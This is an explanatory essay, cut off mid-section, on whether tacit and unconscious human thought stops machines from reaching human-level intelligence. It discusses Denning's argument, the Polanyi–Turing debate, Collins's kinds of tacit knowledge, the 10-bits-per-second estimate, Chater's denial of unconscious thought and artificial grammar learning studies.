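# Tacit and unconscious cognition as a barrier to machine intelligence: the iceberg model of human thought

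## The claim that hidden thought keeps machines from human intelligence

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully put into words, such as how to keep a bicycle upright, how to pick out a friend's face in a crowd, or when a joke would go down badly. Many psychologists and philosophers believe that most human thought is hidden in this way. They often compare the mind to an iceberg, with conscious, verbal reasoning as the small part above water. Since the first electronic computers, some writers have argued that because people cannot describe most of their own intelligence, nobody can put it into a machine, and machines will never match it. In this report, "the iceberg claim" means the view that most human thought is hidden, and "the barrier argument" means the conclusion about machines.

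### Denning's argument

The fullest recent statement of the barrier argument is *Turing's Mistake*, a July 2026 book by Peter Denning, a computer scientist best known for his work on how computers manage memory. The title refers to Alan Turing, the British mathematician who founded theoretical computer science. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with an imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Denning (2026) argues that Turing wrongly assumed that intelligence needs no body and that such a test can detect it. In Denning's view, both assumptions leave out tacit knowledge. His argument has three premises and a conclusion.

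1. Human intelligence depends on tacit knowledge.
2. A machine works only on what someone or something has encoded in it, that is, stored in a physical form it can use.
3. It is impossible to encode tacit knowledge.

Therefore no machine can reach human-level intelligence.

Denning's name for the obstacle is "the representation problem". *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, the announcement that the publisher Taylor & Francis issued for the book, lists five domains of tacit knowledge that Denning believes machine learning cannot capture:

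- common sense, which the Cyc project spent forty years trying to write down;
- everyday dealings with other people and with one's surroundings;
- feelings and perceptions;
- performance skills, such as a virtuoso violinist's;
- social and historical culture.

Hidden thought includes several different kinds of things. Much of common sense consists of facts that nobody bothers to mention, a performance skill is something a trained body does, and a feeling is an experience. An obstacle to giving a machine one of these may not be an obstacle to giving it the others, so a single argument has to address each of them.

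Denning uses context to support the premise that intelligence depends on tacit knowledge. A listener needs context to tell sarcasm from sincerity, or anger from teasing. The assumptions in a conversation come from earlier conversations, which rested on still earlier ones, and Denning thinks this sequence has no end. On this account, words are only symbols for meanings that people hold in some other way, and language models handle only the words.

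Denning and Rousse make the clearest case for the premise about encoding in *Can Machines Be in Language?*, an essay published in Communications of the ACM in 2024. They argue that a machine can store a description of a skilled action, but the skill itself can only be demonstrated, "not decomposed to bits". They also argue that it "seems unlikely" that language models could pick up tacit knowledge, because the models learn from what people have written, and people cannot write about their tacit knowledge when they are mostly unaware of it. By 2026, the publisher was describing the book without that hedge, stating that machines can never know what people know tacitly.

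The argument cannot be tested until "depends" and "human-level" are defined more precisely. People may depend on something to do a task that a machine can do without it, as a pocket calculator multiplies without a person's feel for numbers. Denning therefore needs the stronger claim that nothing else could serve the same function as tacit knowledge. The meaning of "human-level" is also unclear. The 2024 essay grants that some language models can now pass the Turing test, but in 2026 Denning maintains that they will never reach the test's objective, machine thought "indistinguishable from human thought". The two statements are consistent only if human-level intelligence is something more than behaviour that a judge cannot tell from a person's.

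Denning still expects networks of AI agents to become capable of severe harm while remaining below human level. He also doubts that anyone can reliably align machines that cannot infer the unspoken context of people's requests.

### Unconscious, non-verbal and emotional thought

The iceberg image combines the claims that most thought is unconscious, that most of it is non-verbal, and that most of it is emotional. A thought can have one of these properties without the others, though they are easy to confuse.

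Evidence that much mental processing is unconscious tells us little about how much of it is emotional or wordless, because these properties do not always occur together. Someone who pictures their childhood kitchen and counts its windows is thinking consciously and in images. Someone who says "a big old house", and would never say "an old big house", is unconsciously following a rule that concerns only words, one that few English speakers could state and most have never noticed. The brain combines the views from two eyes into one scene with depth unconsciously, without words or any noticeable emotion. Anger at an insulting letter is emotional, but it is also fully conscious and easy to name.

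An unconscious process affects behaviour without the person being able to report it, whereas tacit knowledge can guide something the person is attending to closely. For example, a violinist playing a hard passage can be concentrating on the music and still be unable to explain how they move their bow arm.

How much of thought is hidden also matters less to the barrier argument than its defenders tend to suppose. Even if nine-tenths of thought were verbal and easy to state, machines would still fall short if the remaining tenth were indispensable and impossible to encode. If nine-tenths were hidden but machines could pick it up by some route other than description, the size of the hidden part would be no barrier.

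### Icebergs, know-how and a seminar in Manchester

Freud never mentioned an iceberg in his published writings, according to Green (2019) in *Where did Freud's iceberg metaphor of mind come from?*, although introductory psychology textbooks usually credit him with the metaphor. A more likely source is G. Stanley Hall, one of the founders of American psychology. In an 1898 article, which Green transcribed for a mailing list of psychology teachers, Hall mocked theorists who looked for the self in consciousness. He compared them to people who studied icebergs from above the surface and thought the wind moved them, when "about nine-tenths of their mass is submerged" and follows the ocean currents. Hall hosted Freud in America in 1909, and early American books on psychoanalysis repeated the image and credited Hall.

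An anonymous writer in a Quaker magazine had compared the unconscious to an iceberg in 1889, before Hall did. Hall traced the idea to the German psychologist Gustav Fechner, though Green could not establish why. The figure of nine-tenths describes how much of an iceberg is under water, and Hall offered no measurement to show that it also applies to the mind. He used the comparison to argue that psychologists should stop relying on introspection and study children and animals from the outside, and he drew no conclusion from it about machines.

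The philosophical side of the barrier argument has other origins. Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, a presidential address to the Aristotelian Society in London, distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. According to Kremer's *Ryle's “Intellectualist Legend” in Historical Context*, Ryle's target was the doctrine that a practical activity counts as intelligent only because the person inwardly considers propositions, such as rules, while doing it. Ryle objected that this leads to a regress. Considering a rule is itself something people do well or badly. If doing it well required a further act of considering, that act would require another, and nobody would ever act. People must therefore be able to exercise some know-how without considering a rule.

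Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had moved to social studies at the University of Manchester, built a general theory on observations of this sort. His 1966 account of tacit knowing opens with the example of recognizing a face. As retold in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026), people can pick out a familiar face among a million but usually cannot say how. A witness can assemble a likeness from a police Identikit, a stock of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines, but only because the witness can already match each drawing against a remembered whole. The example illustrates Polanyi's best-known sentence, "we can know more than we can tell."

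Polanyi also proposed a structure for tacit knowledge. A person attends *from* many particulars, which Polanyi called subsidiary, *to* the whole they jointly make up. Shifting attention to the particulars breaks up the whole, as when a pianist starts thinking about their fingers and falters. Polanyi held that all knowledge is "either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge", because even a written formula is useless to someone who does not understand what it is for. He did not think of tacit and explicit knowledge as two separate stores. Denning's first premise descends from this thesis.

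Polanyi put the case against thinking machines to Turing in person on 27 October 1949, at a discussion on minds and computing machines held by the Manchester philosophy department. Mathematicians and brain scientists also attended. Blum (2010), in *Michael Polanyi*, prints the notes Polanyi prepared. In them, Polanyi assumes that a computing machine can do exactly what a formal logical procedure can do, which is to handle symbols by exact rules. He then tries to show that minds do more.

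One of Polanyi's arguments relied on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, which shows that any consistent set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements it can neither prove nor refute. A mathematician who reflects on the proof can see that such a statement is true, add it to the axioms, and repeat the process indefinitely. Polanyi was convinced that no machine could do this. The mathematician Max Newman replied at the meeting that the new statements follow a definite rule, so a machine could produce them too.

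Polanyi's other argument, which bears more directly on tacit knowledge, is that rules do not apply themselves. French and Swiss reformers had tried to bind judges to the strict letter of the law, but a body of interpretation grew up around the codes anyway. Immanuel Kant had given the reason: a rule for applying rules would itself need applying, so judgement is a talent that "cannot be taught, but must be practised". Polanyi concluded that nobody can build into a machine what nobody can teach. This conclusion is hasty. The regress shows that at some point something must act without consulting a further rule, and a computer's circuits do this when they carry out an instruction. Polanyi also overlooked the end of Kant's phrase and did not allow for a machine that acquires judgement through practice.

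According to the minutes, published as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, Polanyi told the meeting that a machine is fully specifiable and a mind is not. Turing answered that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. He added that nobody could work out from the outside what programme had been put into even quite a simple machine, and that we are in the same position with the brain. Being unable to read the programme does not show that there is none. Polanyi replied that specifying a mind always brings in elements that remain unspecified. Wolfe Mays, a philosopher who attended, later objected that Turing was treating the mind as the brain, when Polanyi had called only the mind unspecifiable (quoted in Blum). The discussion moved on to nerve cells without settling the point.

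### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

Polanyi applied the single idea of tacit knowledge to recognizing faces, playing the piano and deciding court cases. In 2010, the sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into types according to why it goes unspoken.

*Relational tacit knowledge* is knowledge that someone could state but nobody has, because of secrecy, habit or oversight. When the Japanese company Matsushita was developing a home bread machine in the 1980s, one of its software developers apprenticed herself to a hotel baker. She eventually noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it, and could then tell the engineers.

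*Somatic tacit knowledge* is bodily skill that people cannot perform by following stated rules. Balancing on a bicycle is the usual example.

*Collective tacit knowledge* belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part in the community's life. Driving in traffic depends on it. Drivers learn among other drivers how small a gap they may take and how long they may hesitate before others lose patience, and both vary from city to city.

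Collins thinks that people can make relational knowledge explicit with some effort, and that science can in principle explain somatic knowledge because the body is a physical mechanism. Collective knowledge is the only kind he sees no way to make explicit in the foreseeable future. Chuma and colleagues compare this position with four others, and the views differ widely. The management theorists Nonaka and Takeuchi hold that people can convert tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge through metaphors and models, while Haridimos Tsoukas replies that people can display tacit knowledge but never convert it. If Collins is right, most of Denning's five domains are open to machines in principle, and the remaining barrier is culture and the parts of common sense and daily life that depend on belonging to a society.

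### Writing rules and training on examples

The barrier argument developed alongside one approach to building intelligent machines, in which people write down what they know. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the 1955 proposal that gave the field its name. The proposal conjectured that every feature of intelligence can be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it", though it also listed artificial neural networks as a topic for study.

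Suppose a programmer wants a machine to recognise a handwritten seven. The programmer can write rules telling it to look for a horizontal stroke near the top and a slanting stroke that runs down from its right-hand end. Some people put a bar through their sevens, so the programmer adds an exception. Others write a one that looks much like a seven, so the programmer adds another. Everything the machine can do comes from rules the programmer managed to put into words.

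Training a neural network works differently. A network consists of many simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes a number on. For a picture of a digit, the inputs are the brightnesses of its pixels, and the outputs are scores for each of the ten digits. The numbers the network computes in between for a given picture are called activations.

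The weights start out random, so the network's first answer is a guess. The training program compares the guess with the right answer, which a person has attached to the picture. It then works out, for every weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have brought the guess closer, and moves the weight a little in that direction. After a very large number of corrections, the network recognises sevens that were not in its training pictures. People supplied the pictures, the labels and the method of correction, but no one specified what a seven looks like. The network's learning is stored in its weights, as numbers that nobody wrote and that mean little to anyone who reads them.

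A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. The right answer at each point is the word the writer used next, so no one has to label the text. Developers then usually train the model further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Denning and Rousse describe a procedure in which people score a sample of the model's replies, a second network learns to predict the scores, and those predictions guide further changes to the model's weights.

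Polanyi's assumption about machines still holds in a narrow sense, because the computer follows exact rules. But these are rules for multiplying and adding, and nobody could learn from them how to recognise a seven. Kambhampati, writing in Communications of the ACM in 2021, sums up the history of AI as a move from tasks for which people have explicit knowledge to those for which they have only tacit knowledge. Machines became good at recognising faces and voices once the internet had made labelled examples plentiful.

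### Two meanings of "impossible to encode"

Denning's premise that tacit knowledge is impossible to encode can mean either that nobody can put the knowledge into words or rules, or that no physical record of any kind could contain it.

Writers who defend the barrier argument tend to assume that if people cannot put knowledge into words, a machine cannot represent it. The announcement of Denning's book defines tacit knowledge as understanding that people can neither articulate in words nor capture in any symbolic form a machine can process. Fjelland, in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, an earlier version of the argument, describes tacit knowledge as something that "cannot be articulated and implemented in a computer program". Fenstermacher (2005), in *The Tyranny of Tacit Knowledge*, had already argued that a person's inability to explain some knowledge does not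 imply that a formal representation of it is impossible.

If the premise is that people cannot put some of what they know into words, it is often true. But Denning must then also assume that machines depend on what people can put into words. That holds for machines that run on hand-written rules, but not for trained networks, as face recognition, Polanyi's opening example, shows. Chuma and colleagues describe a commercial webcam system whose builders did not have to explain how anyone recognises a face. The system turns each face into a list of numbers that no one can interpret, and recognises people by matching the lists.

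Denning and Rousse meant their argument to cover machines that are trained. They reason that training needs records, and that people cannot write about what they know tacitly. But people leave traces of tacit knowledge in what they do, even when they never write about it. Hardly anyone writes about the order of adjectives, yet the pattern appears on nearly every page of English, so a machine trained on enough pages is exposed to it. Whether such traces are rich enough for a machine to learn from is a question of fact, and the answer could easily differ between domains. The feel of a chisel in wet oak, for example, is mostly missing from the written record, though a camera or a force sensor might capture some of it.

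If the premise is instead about physical records, it would support Denning's conclusion, but it needs separate evidence. People's inability to explain their skills is not evidence for it, which is the point Turing made in reply to Polanyi. The premise also faces the difficulty that brains and bodies are physical and do hold tacit knowledge. Denning agrees that this knowledge is embodied, admits that how people hold it "is largely a mystery", and even expects neural networks to form tacit knowledge of their own that humans cannot read. To keep human tacit knowledge out of machines, he has to hold that living bodies carry something that no other material could carry or that no instrument could ever detect. That may be true, but not knowing how people hold tacit knowledge gives us little reason to believe it.

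Denning can fairly say that a recording of a violinist holds the outcome and not the skill, because it stores one performance but not the ability to give another. A machine that has encoded a skill should manage pieces, faces or conversations that were not among its examples, so a fair test would have to include them.

Even then, people disagree about what success would prove. Collins counts a machine that performs a human task as one way of making the knowledge explicit, since engineers can take the machine apart and explain what each piece contributes. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, objects that the layers between a neural network's input and output are too tangled for anyone to decompose, so the machine can have the skill while the knowledge stays as tacit as before. Lowney takes this as support for Polanyi, and it may well be. But it doesn't support Denning, because the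 machine still has the skill even if the knowledge stays tacit.

Some of Denning's claims would survive all of this, because they concern experience more than ability. He writes that a robot without a biological body cannot grasp how a musician feels while playing beautiful music, or how an audience feels while hearing it. How well a robot played would neither confirm nor refute that.

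## How much of thinking is unconscious: the 95 percent figure and the 10 bits per second

About nine-tenths of an iceberg is underwater, but writers on the mind have given their own percentages for unconscious thought, usually 95. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson gave that figure in their 1999 book *Philosophy in the Flesh*, calling it a rule of thumb among cognitive scientists. In a 2016 blog post about Donald Trump, Lakoff gave a higher figure, writing that "an estimated 98 percent of thought is unconscious", but he did not say who had made the estimate. Pasanek's *Conscious thought is the tip of the iceberg* copies the post into an online collection of metaphors for the mind.

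Lakoff's reason was that all thought uses neural circuitry to which nobody has conscious access. By this standard the figure should be 100 percent, and even someone doing long division aloud would be thinking unconsciously. But a person can be fully aware of a thought without being aware of the circuitry that produces it.

Lakoff doesn't use the number against machines, either. In Edge's 1999 interview about the book, *Philosophy in the Flesh*, he says that people can think only what their embodied brains permit, which seems to support Denning. But he also says that computer models of neural circuits can both control movement and draw inferences about it.

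### Bargh's joke

The social psychologist John Bargh has explained where the 95 percent figure came from. His article "The Automaticity of Everyday Life", on how much of what people do happens automatically, appeared in a 1997 volume with commentaries by other psychologists and a closing reply by Bargh. He used the figure in answering two of the critics, Roy Baumeister and Kristin Sommer. He later told the writer of O'Reilly's *Communicating The New*, a book about innovation, that the number was a light-hearted reference, in a friendly debate, to a soap advertisement that promised "99.44% pure". He thought it "important not to take at least my and Baumeister's figures too seriously". He still maintains, however, that the vast majority of brain activity is automatic or unconscious.

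The dates make it possible that a joke about soap became a scientific rule of thumb within two years, but they don't establish that it did. A rule of thumb has no named source, so Lakoff and Johnson may have got the number elsewhere, and Bargh may have been playing on a figure that psychologists already used. The account of the joke also depends on Bargh's own recollection. We can be more confident that neither figure came from a measurement.

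Bargh's figure also describes automatic behaviour, while Lakoff's describes unconscious thought. These differ because people are often well aware of doing something automatically, such as flinching. Measuring Lakoff's percentage would require deciding where one thought ends and the next begins, then counting the thoughts that nobody can report.

### Ten bits a second

The best attempt at measurement is *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), published in *Neuron*, which estimates how fast information passes through a person, from the senses to a finished action. It uses a unit that is easier to count, the bit, which is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely options. In Twenty Questions, twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one thing from 2²⁰, or about a million. A player who takes a few seconds to think of that thing is choosing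 at 10 bits a second or less.

Most actions are not equally likely, so Zheng and Meister use the standard measure of uncertainty, called entropy:

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here A is the set of actions a person might take in the next second, and p(a) is the probability of each. They start with the total uncertainty about the person's next action and subtract the uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows the task and everything the person has done so far. A typist might strike a key in 91 milliseconds or in 92. The difference makes the typist slightly harder to predict but doesn't change the text, so it counts as noise.

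An advanced typist copying a manuscript manages 120 words a minute, which is 2 words a second. At 5 characters a word, that is 10 keystrokes a second. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.7 bits, but English is so predictable that a character carries only about 1 bit. Few readers need help to finish "the next let". So the typist's rate is:

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

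Typists depend on this predictability and slow down drastically when copying random characters. Most people also type at well below 10 bits a second. The New York Times (2024) reports that 168,000 volunteers in a Finnish study averaged 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits a second by the same arithmetic.

Finger movement may limit how fast the typist can go. To test this, Zheng and Meister looked at a sport in which people study a Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. When Tommy Cherry set a record of 12.78 seconds in 2023, he spent about 5.5 of them studying the cube. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second. That is about the rate of an advanced typist, even though studying the cube requires hardly any finger movement.

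Their survey covers a wide range of other tasks.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the top rank | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 |
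| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

The last three rates are several times higher than the headline 10 bits per second. The speech figure measures information in the sounds, and Zheng and Meister point out that it ignores much of the redundancy in language. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites it alongside another team's estimate of about 13 bits per second at the level of words.

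For reading, Zheng and Meister assume that the eye takes in 7 to 9 new letters at each pause of 200 to 250 milliseconds. This may overestimate reading speed. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) puts it at 238 words a minute for non-fiction, or about 20 bits a second by the arithmetic used for the typist. So "10 bits" is a round number for a range of roughly 5 to 50 bits a second.

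### Dividing a billion by ten

The senses take in far more than 10 bits a second. A cone, a light-detecting cell in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits a second, and an eye has about 6 million cones, so one eye can take in about 1.6 billion bits a second. Zheng and Meister round this to a billion and divide it by 10 to get a ratio of 100 million, which they call the sifting number. They think it may be the largest unexplained number in brain science.

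A supporter of the iceberg claim could argue that if a typist uses 10 bits out of a billion, 99.999999 percent of what comes in through the eyes never shows up in the typing. They could do the same calculation with an older table, reproduced by Xie and Alanwar, which lists 10 million bits a second for vision and at most about 40 for conscious processing.

But the brain discards most of the missing bits rather than turning them into unconscious thoughts. While the typist works, the cones also respond to the grain of the paper and the brightness of every patch of the desk, and the typist doesn't have to think about any of it, even unconsciously. The discarding starts inside the eye. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye, and at 50 spikes a second and 2 bits a spike they can carry about 100 million bits a second, less than a tenth of what the cones can. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate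 of 10 million bits a second for the same fibres, scaled up from recordings in guinea pigs. Counting from these fibres instead of the cones therefore gives a ratio ten or a hundred times smaller, though the person is thinking just as much.

The ratio also does not measure how much work happens between input and output. Zheng and Meister mention AlexNet, an early neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, reducing an image of 1.2 million bits to a 10-bit label. Recognising what is in a photograph takes a lot of computation. A program that sorted photographs into 1,000 grades of brightness would have the same ratio, but it would only need to add up the pixels.

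The figure of 10 bits per second also doesn't measure conscious thought. It includes every keystroke a skilled typist makes, even though skilled typists need very little attention to find the keys.

### What a kitten learns from stripes

The brain might still be storing the rest of the input without our noticing. Zheng and Meister answer this objection with experiments in which scientists raised kittens surrounded by vertical black and white stripes. Because the kittens could tilt their heads, the stripes they saw varied by up to about 20 degrees from vertical. The experience partly rewired their visual cortex without any deliberate learning.

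Edges occur at all angles across 180 degrees in an ordinary environment, but they covered only 40 degrees in the striped one. Even if a kitten's brain adjusted perfectly to the change, it learned log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. Zheng and Meister expect the brain to learn similarly little from other visual regularities, such as the mix of colours in natural scenes. These are much the same everywhere in the field of view, so the brain doesn't have to learn them separately for each point.

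The kitten shows that a flood of unconscious input can leave very little behind. It doesn't show that unconscious learning is always so meagre. The calculation covers a single property of the visual world, and one that is unusually simple to describe. A person who has learned to recognise several hundred faces has learned something different about each of them, and so has a child who has picked up several thousand words. (Experiments on unconscious learning in people test more complicated patterns than stripes.)

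A person who took in 10 bits a second, day and night for a hundred years, would take in about 30 billion bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister add at most 0.8 gigabytes for the genome and note that the total would fit on a key-ring memory stick. On this estimate, the amount of knowledge a machine would have to store is no barrier to machine intelligence, whether or not people can state that knowledge.

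The estimate assumes that unconscious learning is subject to the same limit as deliberate memorising. Zheng and Meister accept that it might not be, but say that nobody has proposed a convincing way around the limit. The AI researcher Yann LeCun counts the raw input instead. By his arithmetic, which Xie and Alanwar cite, a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, fifty times the text in the largest training sets. This visual input is about 250,000 times what Zheng and Meister allow for a whole lifetime. The amount that people learn from presumably lies between the two.

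### Standing, walking and tripping

The main published objection is that Zheng and Meister left out most of what the nervous system does. In a 2025 comment in Nature Neuroscience, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argue that the limit seems to hold for deliberate cognition but not for the unconscious control of movement. According to Xie and Alanwar's summary, the two argue that controlling movement occupies most of the neurons in the brain and spinal cord and accounts for most of the information a person handles. Sauerbrei had already told The New York Times that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but he called Zheng and Meister's argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

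Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, explains what the figure of 10 bits per second leaves out. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides only a few times a second which face to turn. Each turn also involves placing the fingers, steadying the grip and correcting by touch, but these add nothing to the count because they serve a decision already counted. Similarly, a few words can convey a great deal to a listener who shares the speaker's history and surroundings, but the measure counts only the words. Jiang adds that the existing estimates come from outward behaviour, so a faster stream of inner plans or meanings remains possible.

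Zheng and Meister don't appear to have published a reply. When the paper came out, Meister discussed likely critics in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, but he had in mind a critic who blames slow fingers, and the cube solver example already answers that objection. Their definition of noise doesn't answer Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's objection either, because whether a movement counts as noise depends on the task. A small calf twitch is noise when someone is typing, but it helps them stay upright on a moving bus.

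If Sauerbrei and Pruszynski are right, most of what the nervous system does is unconscious, as the iceberg image suggests. But the unconscious part would then be largely the control of muscles, which is Collins's somatic knowledge, rather than the hidden beliefs and judgements that most people imagine.

### Chater's case against unconscious thought

Zheng and Meister are also puzzled that people can pursue only one line of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another. "If we could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel," Meister told Scientific American, the gap between input and behaviour would not be so large. A busy unconscious mind would supply these parallel thoughts, but Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist at Warwick Business School, argues that we don't have any.

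*There Is No Such Thing as Unconscious Thought* (Nautilus, 2018), an extract from Chater's book *The Mind Is Flat*, begins with the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who would struggle with a problem for days, give up, and later find that a solution had popped into his mind. Poincaré supposed that his unconscious had kept working on the problem. Chater thinks this is impossible because the brain solves a hard problem using vast networks of slow neurons working together. If connected neurons were working on different problems, the signals between them wouldn't help with either problem.

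Chater explains sudden insight another way. Some photographs look like meaningless blotches until the viewer suddenly sees a Dalmatian. This happens even to people who stare at the picture without a break, which leaves no time for background work. Chater says a break helps because it clears away failed attempts, so the person can find the answer in a single step when they return to the problem, even briefly. This would explain why nobody who has given up on 17 × 17 suddenly thinks of 289 while doing something else, since multiplication takes several steps even when someone looks at the problem afresh.

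Chater also tested the idea with Elizabeth Maylor and Greg Jones. They asked people to name as many foods as they could, as many countries, or as many items from either category. People given both categories can switch to countries when they run short of foods. If the mind had been searching for countries in the background, people should have a batch of them ready when they switch, and should name items much faster overall than people given only one category. The experimenters found no sign of this. Each search seemed to stop as soon as the other began.

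This is good evidence against background searches of memory, and it makes it harder to believe that people work on mathematical problems unconsciously for days. It has no bearing on the hidden processes that let us see a dog in a pattern of blotches. Chater doesn't dispute that these processes exist, but he denies that they are thoughts. He also makes an exception for routine and highly practised activities, which include much of what Polanyi meant by tacit knowledge.

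Jim Davies, a cognitive scientist at Carleton University, replied five days later in *Many of Our Beliefs Are Unconscious* (Nautilus, 2018). Davies says that Chater dislikes the iceberg image because it implies that the hidden part is made of the same stuff as the visible part and could come to the surface. Davies thinks that some of the hidden part is made of the same stuff and does surface. Someone listing foods might take two minutes to think of "eggplant", but they believed that eggplant was a food all along. Davies accuses Chater of reaching his conclusion by tailoring the definition of "thought".

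Davies also argues that people *use* beliefs they aren't conscious of. He imagines a driver, Pat, who is planning dinner as she approaches a red light. The car in the left lane is signalling a left turn, and she pulls into the right lane. Some part of her mind has apparently worked out that the car would hold her up while it waited for oncoming traffic. If she recognised the car as a friend's, she could turn her attention to the signal at once.

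The eggplant example shows that people have beliefs they aren't currently thinking about. Chater could accept that without accepting unconscious thinking, since a fact can stay in memory without anything being done with it. Pat's case is harder for him, but she may not have reasoned at all. After years of driving, seeing a blinking light in one lane could be enough to make her move into the other by habit. Davies's example doesn't settle whether she reasoned unconsciously or acted from habit, but either way she acted on knowledge she wasn't attending to.

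What a machine has to do depends on which view is right. If Chater is right, there is no hidden reasoner for it to copy. It has to make single leaps like the one that lets people see the Dalmatian, and put them in a useful order. Neural networks have made leaps of this kind since AlexNet in 2012, and language models now routinely work through problems in written steps. The leaps may still be hard to learn, because what Poincaré could see at a glance depended on a lifetime of mathematics.

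If Davies is right, the hidden part also includes a huge stock of ordinary beliefs. People can bring these to mind and state them one at a time, so the difficulty in writing them down is that there are so many. With skills, however, what people say can be wrong. Davies's student Jay Jennings ran an experiment with a ball that spirals through a tube. People wrongly expect the ball to keep spiralling after it comes out, but when they try to catch it, their hands go to the right place. A programmer who relied on what they said would build their mistake into the machine, while a network trained on recordings of their hand movements could learn where the ball actually goes.

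## Learning without knowing what was learned: artificial grammar experiments

People who know where to reach for a ball have had years of practice, so nobody can say when they learned to do it or whether they noticed at the time. To observe this kind of learning from start to finish, psychologists need a pattern that no participant has met before. In 1967 the American psychologist Arthur Reber created one from letters. He believed that people had learned a regularity without intending to and without being able to state it, and he coined the term "implicit learning" to describe this.

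Language is the usual example outside the laboratory, since small children learn to follow grammatical rules that few adults could explain. If people pick up much of their tacit knowledge this way, Denning's argument works only if machines cannot do the same.

### A grammar to try

An artificial grammar is a set of rules about the order of letters. A cut-down version of Reber's has four steps:

1. Start with T.
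2. Add as many S's as you like, or none.
3. Add an X.
4. Finish with either S or XVV.

These rules allow TXS, TSXS and TSSXXVV. They don't allow TSVXS, which breaks the rules at the third letter because a V can come only after two X's. *Implicit and Explicit Learning in Psychology and SLA* (Sawyer, 1996) reproduces Reber's full grammar, which also uses the letter P and has more loops, so it allows strings such as TSXXTVPS.

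Reber asked people to memorise strings, giving some of them strings that followed a set of rules and others random strings. The more rule-following strings people had worked on, the easier they found it to memorise new ones. Reber then told them that the strings followed rules, without saying what the rules were, and asked them to sort new strings by whether they followed those rules. Participants couldn't report the rules, but *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) reports that they sorted 79 percent of the 44 test strings correctly, when guessing would get about 50 percent.

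Later experiments usually found a smaller effect. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry put typical accuracy at about 65 percent in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning* (1991). For *Application of implicit knowledge*, Dienes, Kurz and colleagues tested 127 psychology students in Salzburg. Some students saw 20 strings, four at a time, and wrote them down from memory. Those who did this once later sorted 62 percent of the test strings correctly, and those who did it twice sorted 66 percent. Students who had never seen the list sorted 54 percent correctly by going on which strings felt natural, so studying it added only 8 to 12 percentage points.

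Reber concluded from his experiments that people learn the grammar unconsciously, and that what they learn is abstract, capturing the rules and not just the strings. In one of his later studies, people who tried to work out the rules did worse than people who memorised the strings. But Donelson Dulany and two colleagues found no difference when they repeated that comparison in 1984, and neither did Dienes, Broadbent and Berry. In another study, Reber swapped the letters for a new set before the test, and people did almost as well as before.

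### What letter pairs can do

Dulany's team also asked people to mark each test string, underlining the part that made it lawful or crossing out the part that made it unlawful. People did this reasonably well, and their marks were enough to predict their judgements. Dulany concluded that they had consciously learned many small, imperfect rules of their own. Reber replied that people might have judged by intuition and made up the marks afterwards. Dulany's team then used a computer simulation to show that invented justifications would have been much less accurate than people's marks.

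The small rules could simply specify which letters can go next to each other. TXS, TSXS and TSSXXVV contain eight different pairs: TX, XS, TS, SX, SS, XX, XV and VV. Someone who knew only these pairs, and rejected any string containing an unfamiliar one, would judge four new strings as follows.

| New string | Unfamiliar pairs | Judgement from pairs | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSSSXS | none | lawful | lawful |
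| TXXVV | none | lawful | lawful |
| TSXVS | VS | unlawful | unlawful |
| TXSXS | none | lawful | unlawful |

They get three out of four right. They wrongly accept TXSXS because every pair in it is familiar, even though the rules require the string to stop at the first S after an X. If an experimenter asked for the rules of the grammar, this person would have nothing to say and would look just like one of Reber's participants.

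Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, tested this explanation on 264 psychology students in Paris. In their first experiment, 59 students spent ten minutes studying 20 lawful strings, while another 30 studied a list of loose letter pairs taken from the same strings. The students with the pairs couldn't have learned the grammar because they never saw a whole string. They still sorted 61 percent of the test strings correctly, against 59 percent for the students who had seen whole strings. (This comparison leaves out strings that begin with an unlawful letter, which a list of pairs can't reveal. With those included, the students who had seen whole strings did better, by about 62 percent to 57.)

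The second experiment used strings like TXSXS, in which lawful pairs appear in the wrong place. Students who had studied lawful strings rejected strings with an unlawful pair about 20 percentage points more often than lawful ones. When the only fault was a misplaced pair, the difference fell to 7 points. This was small but better than chance, so the students knew something besides which pairs were lawful. Most of this extra knowledge seems to have been about how strings begin.

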